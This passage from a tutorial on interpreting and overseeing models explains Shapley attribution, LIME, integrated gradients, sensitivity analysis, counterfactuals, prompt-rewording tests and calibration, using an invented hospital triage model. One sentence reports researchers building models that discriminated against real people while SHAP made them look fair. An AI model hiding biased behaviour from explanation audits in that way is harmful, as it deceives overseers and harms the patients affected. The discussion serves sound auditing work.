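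An average is a convenient baseline but often an odd one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, draw on social science research which finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with one they had expected. They point out that a model's average output may be one that nobody would expect. In the triage hospital, for example, no patient has the average score of 16.8. A doctor who wonders why this patient isn't going to intensive care would learn most from the last row of the table, where the baseline is a patient who does go there.

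### What an overseer can read from a share

The model scored this patient 17.2 points above average, and Shapley's method assigns 15.6 of those points to her low blood pressure. The +15.6 share describes the model's arithmetic, but people easily read more into it.

One mistake is to treat a share as a cause of illness. The share of −6 for asthma reflects the care that such patients used to get, not protection from the disease. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and the data rarely satisfy. A doctor who knows this can still use the share, because a negative share for a lung disease ought to surprise her and she can report it.

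An input's share also differs from the effect of changing that input. If the patient's blood pressure were normal, her score would fall by 22 points, not by its share of 17 or 15.6. If she were younger, her score would fall by 18. Without asthma, it would rise by 6, to 40, and she would go to intensive care. Asthma has the smallest share of the three under both baselines above, but it is the only input whose change would alter the recommendation. Sensitivity analysis is the right tool for finding such changes.

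Part of the problem is that these shares divide the score, while the doctor acts on the recommendation. Shapley's method can also divide the recommendation, if intensive care counts as 1 and the ward as 0. Age and blood pressure then get +⅙ each and asthma gets −⅓, measured against the patient with none of the three features. The shares sum to zero because the recommendation for both patients is the ward. Asthma now has the largest share in absolute value. A hospital that buys an attribution tool should therefore find out which output the tool divides.

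With inputs that vary by degree, even the sign of a share can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population with a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2 and the average score is 0, so the share of x is +2. She might conclude that a higher x would raise her score further, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in x would lower her score.

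Training in statistics doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading feature attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP had calculated but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple one that is meant to hold only near the case being explained. It was designed to work with any classifier (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The software generates variations of the patient's data, runs the model on each and gives more weight to those that resemble the original. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with a penalty that keeps the formula short, and presents the coefficients as the explanation.

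The coefficients depend on what counts as near. Without the penalty, if the software uses only the example patient and the three patients who differ from her in one respect, the formula that fits them gives 18 points to age, 22 to blood pressure and −6 to asthma. If the software instead uses all eight types of patient with equal weight, the best fit is 13, 17 and −6. These happen to be the Shapley values against the patient with none of the features, but the formula gives the example patient a score of 31.5 instead of her actual 34.

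Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, sacrifice completeness, consistency or both. They also derive the weights that make the same kind of fit return Shapley values, and this method became the version of SHAP that works with any model. LIME's random sampling also adds some uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

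Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks and other models that have slopes, meaning rates at which the output changes as an input changes. Using only the slope at the patient's own values can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1.

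Their solution is to move from the baseline to the patient in a straight line and average the slopes on the way. For a model F, a patient x and a baseline x′, the share of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. To try this on the triage model, treat each yes or no as a number between 0 and 1. At point α on the line, the slope for age is 8 + 10α, because the extra ten points come in gradually as blood pressure changes too. Its average over the whole line is 13. Blood pressure gets 17 and asthma −6, again the same as the Shapley values.

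Attribution methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and they compare the case (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one along the entire straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley's method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

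Integrated gradients is more practical for large inputs. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, it needs between 20 and 300 runs of the network, whereas the 10,000 pixels in a small image have far too many possible orders to try. But its results depend just as much on the baseline. The researchers suggest a black image as the baseline for image recognition. The formula then gives any pixel that is already black a share of zero, even if a dark patch is what a radiologist should look at.

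The original paper also claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports counterexamples found by other researchers and proves four replacement results from different sets of properties.

### Objections to Shapley values, and the replies

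The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only after someone has decided how to define the model's output when some inputs are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different definitions give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They prefer to compare each case with a single explicit baseline, and prove a uniqueness result for that method.

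The choice matters most when inputs are correlated. Suppose the hospital also recorded inhaler use, all patients with asthma and no others used one, and the triage model did not use this input. Interventional Shapley values, which vary each input independently of the others, give asthma −5.4 and the inhaler 0 relative to the average patient. Conditional Shapley values account for what each input reveals about the rest. Because inhaler use reveals asthma perfectly, both inputs get −2.7. An overseer using conditional values to look for the fault in the formula would therefore see only half of asthma's effect.

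But suppose the model used the inhaler and ignored asthma. Interventional values would give asthma zero, and a safety officer checking whether the model harmed patients with asthma could miss the harm. Conditional values would reveal the connection between asthma and the model's output.

Another weakness of interventional values is that the software has to run the model on patients who can't exist, such as one with asthma and no inhaler. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved well on the artificial cases, so that SHAP made the models look fair.

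The main reply to this objection is that neither version is right in general. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that people should use interventional values to learn what the model does with its inputs, and conditional values to learn about patterns in the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two in a single decomposition. The interventional version seems the better default for overseeing a model, and it is also the one most people use in practice. However, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

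Kumar and colleagues also object to how Shapley values treat combinations. If a model multiplies together independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same share, even when one is far larger than the others. Splitting the ten extra points evenly in the triage model causes a milder version of this problem, because the shares of 13 and 17 don't show that the model adds points for the combination. One remedy is to give shares to groups of inputs. Age and low blood pressure together would get +30 and asthma −6, with no need to split the ten points. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate shares can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that shares for groups can succeed.

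The most sweeping objection to Shapley values comes from papers on logic-based explanation. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider rules that guarantee a prediction but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one such rule, and show that irrelevant inputs can get non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant input can even outrank a relevant one in yes/no functions of any number of inputs.

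The triage model shows part of the problem. It recommends the ward for every patient with asthma, so "asthma" alone guarantees the example patient's recommendation, and no other minimal rule covers her. Her age and blood pressure are therefore irrelevant by this definition. Yet they get the two largest shares when the method divides the score, and a sixth each when it divides the recommendation instead.

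This refutes Shapley values only if one accepts that definition of relevance. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which predates the objection, argues that there are two equally valid ideas of a true attribution. Shapley values give average weights over many variations of a case, and minimal rules identify which inputs were enough to produce the output in this one. That seems right, because a doctor who wants to know why this patient is on the ward needs the rule, while a safety officer who wants to know how the model builds its scores needs something closer to the average weights. The objection still holds against ranking inputs by their Shapley values and ignoring the ones at the bottom.

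Critics of Shapley values have also proposed fixes. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to the averaging, which includes sets of inputs that an explanation should leave out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) develops "corrected SHAP scores" but leaves computing them exactly to future work.

### The impossibility result

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that there is a limit to what a person can infer about a model's behavior near a given case from the share that SHAP or integrated gradients assigns to an input. This includes whether the score would rise if the input went up a little.

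Suppose a model scores patients only by their blood pressure. The baseline reading of 120 scores 10, and a patient with a reading of 80 scores 34. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the two scores, so blood pressure's share is +24. That share is the same whether the score rises steadily from 10 to 34 as the pressure falls, or climbs to 44 at a reading of 90 and then comes down to 34. But if the patient's pressure drops slightly further, her score goes up in the first model and down in the second.

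The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends on its own effect alone. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the overseer's inference as a statistical test between two possible behaviours of the model. Specificity is the probability that she accepts a hypothesis such as "the score rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that might be in use. For any test that relies only on the attribution,

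specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and she could do as well by tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the input can take a range of values around the patient's, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the overseer cares about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that combine any behaviour near the patient with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. The theorem doesn't apply to the triage model because its inputs are yes or no.

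The theorem shows that attribution methods satisfying completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for questions about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Feature attribution is still useful despite these limits. The shares still correctly divide the output relative to the baseline, and most attribution methods recover the behaviour of a linear model. The plain slope at the patient's values reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change matters, which complete and linear methods can't guarantee. An overseer who knows more about the model than that it is a neural network may also be able to rule out the troublesome cases.

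Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since attributions might be more reliable on real networks than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images, and sampled twenty test cases for each. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The networks were small, and both tasks concern small changes to one input, which favours local methods. But people do use SHAP for such tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that read Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

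They advise defining the question and then testing it directly by running the model on many altered inputs. This can take a lot of computation. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. For a small hospital model, though, a computer would finish that many runs very quickly.

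### When attributions are informative

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain which models attribution suits. If someone knows a model's type and has seen its output for one case, many models of that type would still fit. The paper calls an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidates, with complexity measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

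By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. Similarly, slopes are informative about linear models but not about differentiable functions in general. The standard is strict, since an explanation can rule out some candidates and still fail it. It also applies to an explanation of a single case, whereas a safety officer can compare explanations of thousands of cases.

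The triage model shows why prior knowledge matters. A simpler model could start at 10, add 13 for age and 17 for low blood pressure, subtract 6 for asthma, and add nothing for the combination. It would also give the example patient 34, and her shares against the patient with none of the features would still be +13, +17 and −6. But a patient of 75 or over without low blood pressure or asthma scores 18 in the real model and would score 23 in the simpler one. If the developer guaranteed that the model had no combinations, the doctor could reconstruct all of it from one patient's shares. Without that guarantee, the doctor can't tell from those shares which of the two models she has.

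Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make attributions more useful by disclosing how simple or stable the model is, or by supplying explanations that hold for a whole region around the case. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine these methods being appropriate under the AI Act. Courts don't have to accept their definition of "informative", but a hospital could reasonably ask its supplier for both additions.

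There is less evidence about which methods are reliable for language models. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines six attribution methods on two classifiers based on BERT, a family of language models that is small by current standards. It finds that methods can systematically favour particular words or positions in a text, and that this bias can come from the method, the type of model or the random seed. An overseer might therefore see a word highlighted because of its position in the sentence.

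Attribution is even harder for free-form answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced an answer, but concedes that there is no definite truth about a large model's internal process to test these estimates against. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that attribution added after training can work in principle but is not guaranteed to, because standard training optimises only for prediction. It uses this argument to support its own alternative of building models to be interpretable from the start.

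## Finding what would change the output with sensitivity analysis

Asthma has the smallest share of the example patient's score, but it is the only one of her three features that keeps her out of intensive care. Sensitivity analysis can find such features. Its local form starts from a single case and changes one input, either to another value or by a tiny amount to find the slope of the output. Its global form varies all the inputs over their full ranges and divides the variance of the output among them.

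### Changing one fact about one patient

| Change to the example patient | Score | Difference | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34 | | ward |
| under 75 | 16 | −18 | ward |
| normal blood pressure | 12 | −22 | ward |
| no asthma | 40 | +6 | intensive care |

The recommendation column shows that a doctor should check the asthma entry first, even though asthma moves the score least of the three inputs. If a clerk had ticked the asthma box by mistake, the model's rule would place the patient in intensive care once the entry was corrected, whereas correcting a mistake in either of the other two entries would leave her on the ward.

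### Dividing the variance among the inputs

A safety officer wants to know more broadly which inputs account for the differences between patients' scores. Across the 1,000 patients, the average score is 16.8 and the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 78.48. Sobol indices divide this variance among the inputs.

The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

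where Y is the score and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average score of patients who share a value of that input. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain it as the fraction by which the variance would be expected to fall if someone could fix the input. Patients under 75 average 11.8 points and older ones 21.8. Half the patients are in each group, so the variance of these two averages is 25, and the index for age is 25 / 78.48 = 0.32.

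The expected reduction in variance is an average over the two age groups. The variance is only 26.28 among patients under 75, but it is 80.68 among those 75 or over, because low blood pressure changes their scores by an extra ten points. That is slightly more than the variance for the whole hospital, which is 78.48. The mean of the two groups' variances is 53.48, which is 25 less than the variance for the whole hospital.

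The first-order index leaves out whatever an input does only in combination with others. The total index includes it:

Sᵀᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except i. It gives the share of the variance that remains, on average, once everything else about the patient is known. Age moves the score by 8 points in patients with normal blood pressure (a variance of 16) and by 18 in those with low blood pressure (81). Weighted by four fifths and one fifth, that makes 29, and the total index is 0.37.

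| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Blood pressure | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Asthma | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Age and blood pressure in combination | 0.05 | |

The first-order indices and the interaction add up to 1. The total indices add up to 1.05 because they count the interaction twice.

A model with hundreds of inputs has too many possible patients to list, so software estimates the indices from samples. The technical note *Saltelli Algorithm* gives a formula for the total index. The software draws two random sets of patients, runs the model on one set, replaces the values of one input with those from the other set, and runs the model again. Half the average squared change in the output estimates the variance due to that input. In the triage hospital, swapping the asthma entries changes them for 18 per cent of patients and moves each of those patients' scores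 by six points. The average squared change is therefore 0.18 × 36 = 6.48, and half of that is 3.24, or 0.04 of the total variance.

With three inputs this takes four runs per sampled patient, and each further input adds one. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) warns that the computation required can make variance-based methods impractical for large engineering problems. Measuring slopes at many points instead takes less computation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that, under certain conditions, these slopes give an upper bound on the total index, so a small bound is enough to show that an input contributes little.

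### How a negligible input can decide a case

Modellers use Sobol indices to decide which inputs to measure more carefully and which to hold constant. On the figures above, asthma would be the first candidate to hold constant, but it determines the recommendation for every patient aged 75 or over with low blood pressure, a tenth of the hospital's patients.

As with Shapley shares, part of the discrepancy comes from analysing the score instead of the recommendation. For the recommendation, asthma has a first-order index of 0.01 and a total index of 0.11, which indicates that it acts almost entirely in combination with other inputs. A safety officer who computed only first-order indices would have even less reason to look at asthma than before.

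The indices also depend on who the patients are. In a lung hospital where three in ten patients had asthma, asthma's index for the score would rise from 0.04 to 0.09 with the same formula. The hospital needs the global analysis to see what drives the model in general, but even a well-chosen index is an average over patients, so a low one doesn't justify hiding an input from the ward doctor.

### Counterfactual explanations

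A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. Ideally, the explanation changes the facts as little as possible, so that it describes what the paper calls the "closest possible world" with a different outcome.

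For the example patient, the counterfactual is "without asthma, you would have gone to intensive care". For many other patients, no single change is enough. A patient under 75 with low blood pressure and asthma scores 16. She would score 34 if she were 75 or older and 22 if she did not have asthma, but she would need both changes to reach intensive care, with a score of 40. Of the 910 patients per 1,000 whom the model sends to the ward, 450 would need at least two changes, so software that tried only single changes would find no counterfactual for almost half of them.

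"Closest" also needs a definition. A patient of 75 or over with low blood pressure and no asthma scores 40 and goes to intensive care. She would go to the ward if she were younger (22), if her blood pressure were normal (18) or if she had asthma (34). Each is a single change, but asthma moves the score least and is the only one that should alarm a doctor. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and recommend offering several different counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. Offering several also matters because an organisation allowed to choose just one could pick the least embarrassing and still be telling the truth.

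Wachter and colleagues propose three aims for the affected person: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better result in future. The example patient can't change the fact that she has asthma, so the last aim doesn't help her, but she has excellent grounds for contesting the decision. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since found one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and the kind of explanation it suggested is close to what they proposed.

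Counterfactuals are attractive partly because an organisation can provide them without disclosing how its model works. They also require no knowledge of causes. In one illustration, someone believes a person is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. Her star sign explains the belief, however foolish it is. This is also the main limitation for oversight. The counterfactual shows that the model depends on asthma, but a doctor has to recognise that the dependence is wrong.

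### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one input. The software sets that input to the same value for every patient, keeps their other inputs unchanged and averages the model's outputs. It repeats this for other values and draws a line through the averages. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) classes these plots as global sensitivity methods and counterfactuals as local ones.

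| Input | Average score without the feature | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or over | 11.8 | 21.8 |
| Low blood pressure | 13.4 | 30.4 |
| Asthma | 17.4 | 11.4 |

If the inputs are independent, the first-order Sobol index is the variance of this line divided by the total variance. The plot also shows the direction of the effect, which the index does not. An index of 0.04 for asthma looks harmless, but a downward slope for a lung disease is a reason to question the model. The problem is even clearer in the plot for the recommendation, where the share of patients going to intensive care falls from 10 per cent without asthma to zero with it.

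The averages hide interactions. Low blood pressure adds 12 points for younger patients and 22 for older ones, so the average of 17 is not accurate for any patient. Drawing a separate line for each age group solves the problem here, but only if someone suspects that age matters. None of these plots would help a patient much in contesting her own placement. They are more useful to the safety officer and the auditor.

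### What single changes miss

Testing one change at a time can miss inputs that change a model's recommendation only in combination. An auditor might start with the triage model's most common healthy case, a patient under 75 with normal blood pressure and no asthma, who scores 10. On its own, older age raises the score to 18, low blood pressure raises it to 22, and asthma lowers it to 4. None of these changes alters the recommendation. An auditor who stopped there would report that the model is stable, even though older age and low blood pressure together raise the score to 40 and lead the model to recommend a bed in intensive care.

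Saltelli and colleagues use geometry to show how much such tests leave out. They treat the possible inputs as a cube with the usual case at its centre. Changing one input at a time stays within the largest ball that fits inside the cube, so it never reaches the corners. With three inputs, the ball fills about half the cube. With ten, it fills a quarter of one per cent, and single changes explore only a few lines within it.

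Changing one factor at a time is still common. A review of 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas found that about a third did this. The method is sound only for linear models, and fewer than a tenth of the models were clearly linear. The reviewers suggest that modellers like it because the result is easy to interpret and because large joint changes are more likely to make a model crash. But a crash is worth knowing about, and in their experience a global analysis usually finds errors in the model.

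Their criticism applies to claims about a model in general. A doctor who asks what would change the recommendation for a particular patient is right to start from that patient, but she should also have the software try changing two inputs at a time.

### Patients who cannot exist

Changing inputs separately can create impossible patients, a problem that sensitivity analysis shares with interventional Shapley values. Suppose the hospital again records inhalers, which all its patients with asthma use and no others do. Removing only the asthma creates a patient who uses an inhaler but doesn't have asthma. This isn't a problem for the triage formula, because it only adds up points. But an opaque model with both inputs had no such patients in its training data, so the overseer may learn nothing about real patients from its output.

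Correlation also makes Sobol indices misleading. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives the usual rule that an input with a total index close to zero has no influence, and states that the standard relation between first-order and total indices holds only for independent inputs. Once the hospital records inhalers, asthma keeps its first-order index of 0.04, but its total index drops to zero because the inhaler record already shows who has asthma. The inhaler gets the same two indices, although the model never uses it. A developer who applied the rule without checking for correlation would discard asthma as irrelevant.

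To deal with this in weather models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) suggests changing related inputs together, as a single "super-feature". In the hospital example, that means removing the asthma and the inhaler at the same time. The paper also describes a monsoon study in which the researchers dropped inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. That makes the results simpler, but an overseer would have to remember that a remaining input also represents the related ones that were dropped.

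### Sensitivity and attribution compared

The distinction between sensitivity analysis and attribution depends partly on how the terms are defined. *Rule of Thumb* classifies LIME and SHAP as sensitivity-based methods, and *Position Paper* (2023) argues that interpreting machine-learning models in general can be seen as a form of sensitivity analysis. Shapley's method changes inputs but averages the effects, so its results don't show which change would have altered the decision.

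Higgs and colleagues tested how much explanation methods can disagree. They trained a small neural network to forecast the state of the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow, a short time ahead. Because they knew the equations, they could work out what a correct sensitivity or attribution would look like without using the network. The seven explanation methods fell into three groups: plain slopes, integrated gradients and Shapley values, and methods that in effect multiply a slope by the input's value. The correlation between plain slopes and the third group was close to zero when the researchers took signs into account, and reached only 0.35 when they ignored them.

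So if an overseer's sensitivity and attribution charts disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. More worryingly, the network's explanations departed most from the physics in the calm regions where its forecasts were best. Where small errors don't grow, a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependencies between variables. The test was unusually clean because the system had only three variables and known equations, whereas a hospital has no such equations for its patients. Still, the result is a reason not to accept an explanation just because the predictions are good.

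A sensitivity analysis can describe a model accurately even when the model misrepresents the world. Higgs and colleagues report a study of GraphCast, an AI weather model. The study calculated GraphCast's slopes without numerical error and found that they exaggerated the effect of moisture tenfold compared with a conventional forecasting model. The analysis succeeded because it exposed this fault.

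Other recent work gives reasons to test an attribution by changing the feature and observing the output. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that SHAP may show average effects when the analyst wants local sensitivities, which could mislead anyone studying a subgroup of patients who respond differently from the rest. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model and compared the resulting rankings with measured causal effects. Its central observation is that the two disagree.

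### Changing the wording of a prompt

A language model's input is a text prompt, so the natural sensitivity test is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, something irrelevant has influenced it.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did this on a large scale. They took standard test questions and added typing errors, stray spaces, quotation marks or irrelevant context, or had another model paraphrase them. Checks by a language model and human experts found that 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. With Y as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, they split the variance in two:

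Var(Y) = Var( E[Y | question] ) + E[ Var(Y | question) ]

The first part reflects some questions being harder than others. The second reflects a model answering the same question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The second part's share of the whole is in effect the total Sobol index of the wording. That share was about half for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

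A large share of the variance can still mean few changed answers if the model is accurate, because there is little variance to divide. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so some of the apparent sensitivity may be chance. Both commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Still, the most harmful change to individual words lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

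Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve templates. Under automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the template. When they used a language model to judge whether the answers had the right meaning, the variation almost disappeared. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer format, while Romanou and colleagues also damaged the questions and found paraphrases fairly harmless for most models.

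A model's accuracy can also stay stable while its individual answers change. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, 73 per cent of questions were answered either correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve. For the other 27 per cent, correctness depended on the template. Such changes can cancel out in a test score, but they still matter to the patients whose answers change.

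*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a model that correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and a barrel chest, but changed its answer to fluid on the lungs when the sentences were reordered. The models are old, though, and this kind of test depends on the meaning staying the same, which is doubtful for some of the rewordings. One replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the chest, with "stethoscope".

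The effect of wording also depends on which output the tester measures, as it did with the triage score and recommendation. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36 per cent of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11 per cent to differences between repeated runs of the same prompt. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4 and 34 per cent.

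Passing one such test doesn't prove a model robust. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked language models to pick the top twenty genes from a set of experimental results. Some gave nearly the same list every time they got the same prompt, but a very different list when the wording changed slightly. Pairs of changes can also do far more damage than single ones. Romanou and colleagues found that some pairs cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by up to about 45 per cent, and that the order of the two changes affected the result.

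A hospital using a language model to read its admission notes would therefore need to reword real notes in several ways at once, run each version more than once, and count how many patients' recommendations changed. A large response can be correct, however. Higgs and colleagues point out that a weather system near a tipping point does react strongly to small disturbances. Similarly, a small change can rightly alter the recommendation for a patient one point below the threshold. The overseer has to decide whether the detail that changed the output should have affected it.

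## Reporting how sure the system is with confidence scores

Feature attribution and sensitivity analysis describe how a model arrives at an output, but not how likely the output is to be wrong. An overseer who has forty patients and time to examine five needs to know that likelihood to decide whom to examine. Confidence scores should help her decide. To find out whether they do, someone has to compare the scores with what later happened to the patients.

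### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y the true answer and P̂ the model's confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. The same test applies to the triage score, although it is a risk of death. Of 100 patients who score 40, about 40 should die.

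Few hospitals have enough patients at every value of p, so analysts sort cases into bins and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ ( |Bₘ| / n ) × | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

where n is the number of cases, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) their average confidence and acc(Bₘ) the proportion that the model got right. For the triage score, the average predicted risk and the proportion of patients who died take their places.

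Suppose that a second hospital, also invented, adopts the triage model and follows 1,000 patients:

| Score | Patients | Average predicted risk (%) | Deaths | Observed death rate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 20 | 810 | 13.4 | 109 | 13.5 | under 0.1 |
| 22 | 90 | 22.0 | 20 | 22.2 | 0.2 |
| above 30 | 100 | 39.4 | 50 | 50.0 | 10.6 |

The error is 10.6 points in the top group, the only one in which intensive care is in question, but the ECE is only about 1.1 points because nine patients in ten are in the other two groups. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 10.6 points. With only 100 patients in the group, chance could produce a gap that large a few times in a hundred. The safety officer would therefore want more cases before changing the model, but she could warn the doctors straight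 away.

Bins can also hide errors that cancel out. If this hospital has the same mix of patients as the first, the 109 deaths in the lowest group might be 51 among the 360 patients who scored 10, 50 among the 360 who scored 18, and 8 among the other 90. The model's scores would then be about four points too low for the patients who scored 10 and about four points too high for those who scored 18. If these two sets of patients had separate bins, the ECE would be 4.1 points instead of 1.1.

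A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Since 179 of the 1,000 patients died, software that gave everyone a 17.9 per cent risk would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help anyone decide who gets a bed. That decision requires discrimination, which means giving higher scores to patients who die than to patients who survive. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination and needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

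### Recalibrating a model

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were often overconfident, and traced this partly to training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 per cent while the probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, leaves the network alone and adjusts its output. A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each possible answer k and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them all by one number T, so that the new confidence is

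q = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) ]

A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two possible answers and T = 2, a confidence of 95 per cent becomes 81 per cent, and 60 becomes 55. Developers choose the T that makes the true answers most probable on cases they kept out of training. Dividing the model's scores by T doesn't change which answer comes first, so accuracy stays the same. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, this method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

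Temperature scaling would not fix the model in the second hospital. For a yes-or-no outcome, it moves all the probabilities towards 50 per cent or all of them away from it. Setting T = 1.5 would raise the top group's 39.4 per cent to only 43, and would also raise the lowest group's correct 13.4 to 22. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the raw score by one number and adds another. It could raise the top group to 50 and leave the lowest at 13.4, but this would also move the middle group from 22 to 25.

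Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin. Every patient who scored above 30 would get a new score of 50, so patients with asthma who scored 34 would now go to intensive care. They belong there, but they would go only because they share a bin with patients who don't have asthma. Guo and colleagues found that binning tends to change a model's predictions and make them less accurate.

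All these methods assume that future cases resemble the ones used for the adjustment. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted. A supplier's calibration report from one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the system will be at another.

### When a calibrated score is unsafe

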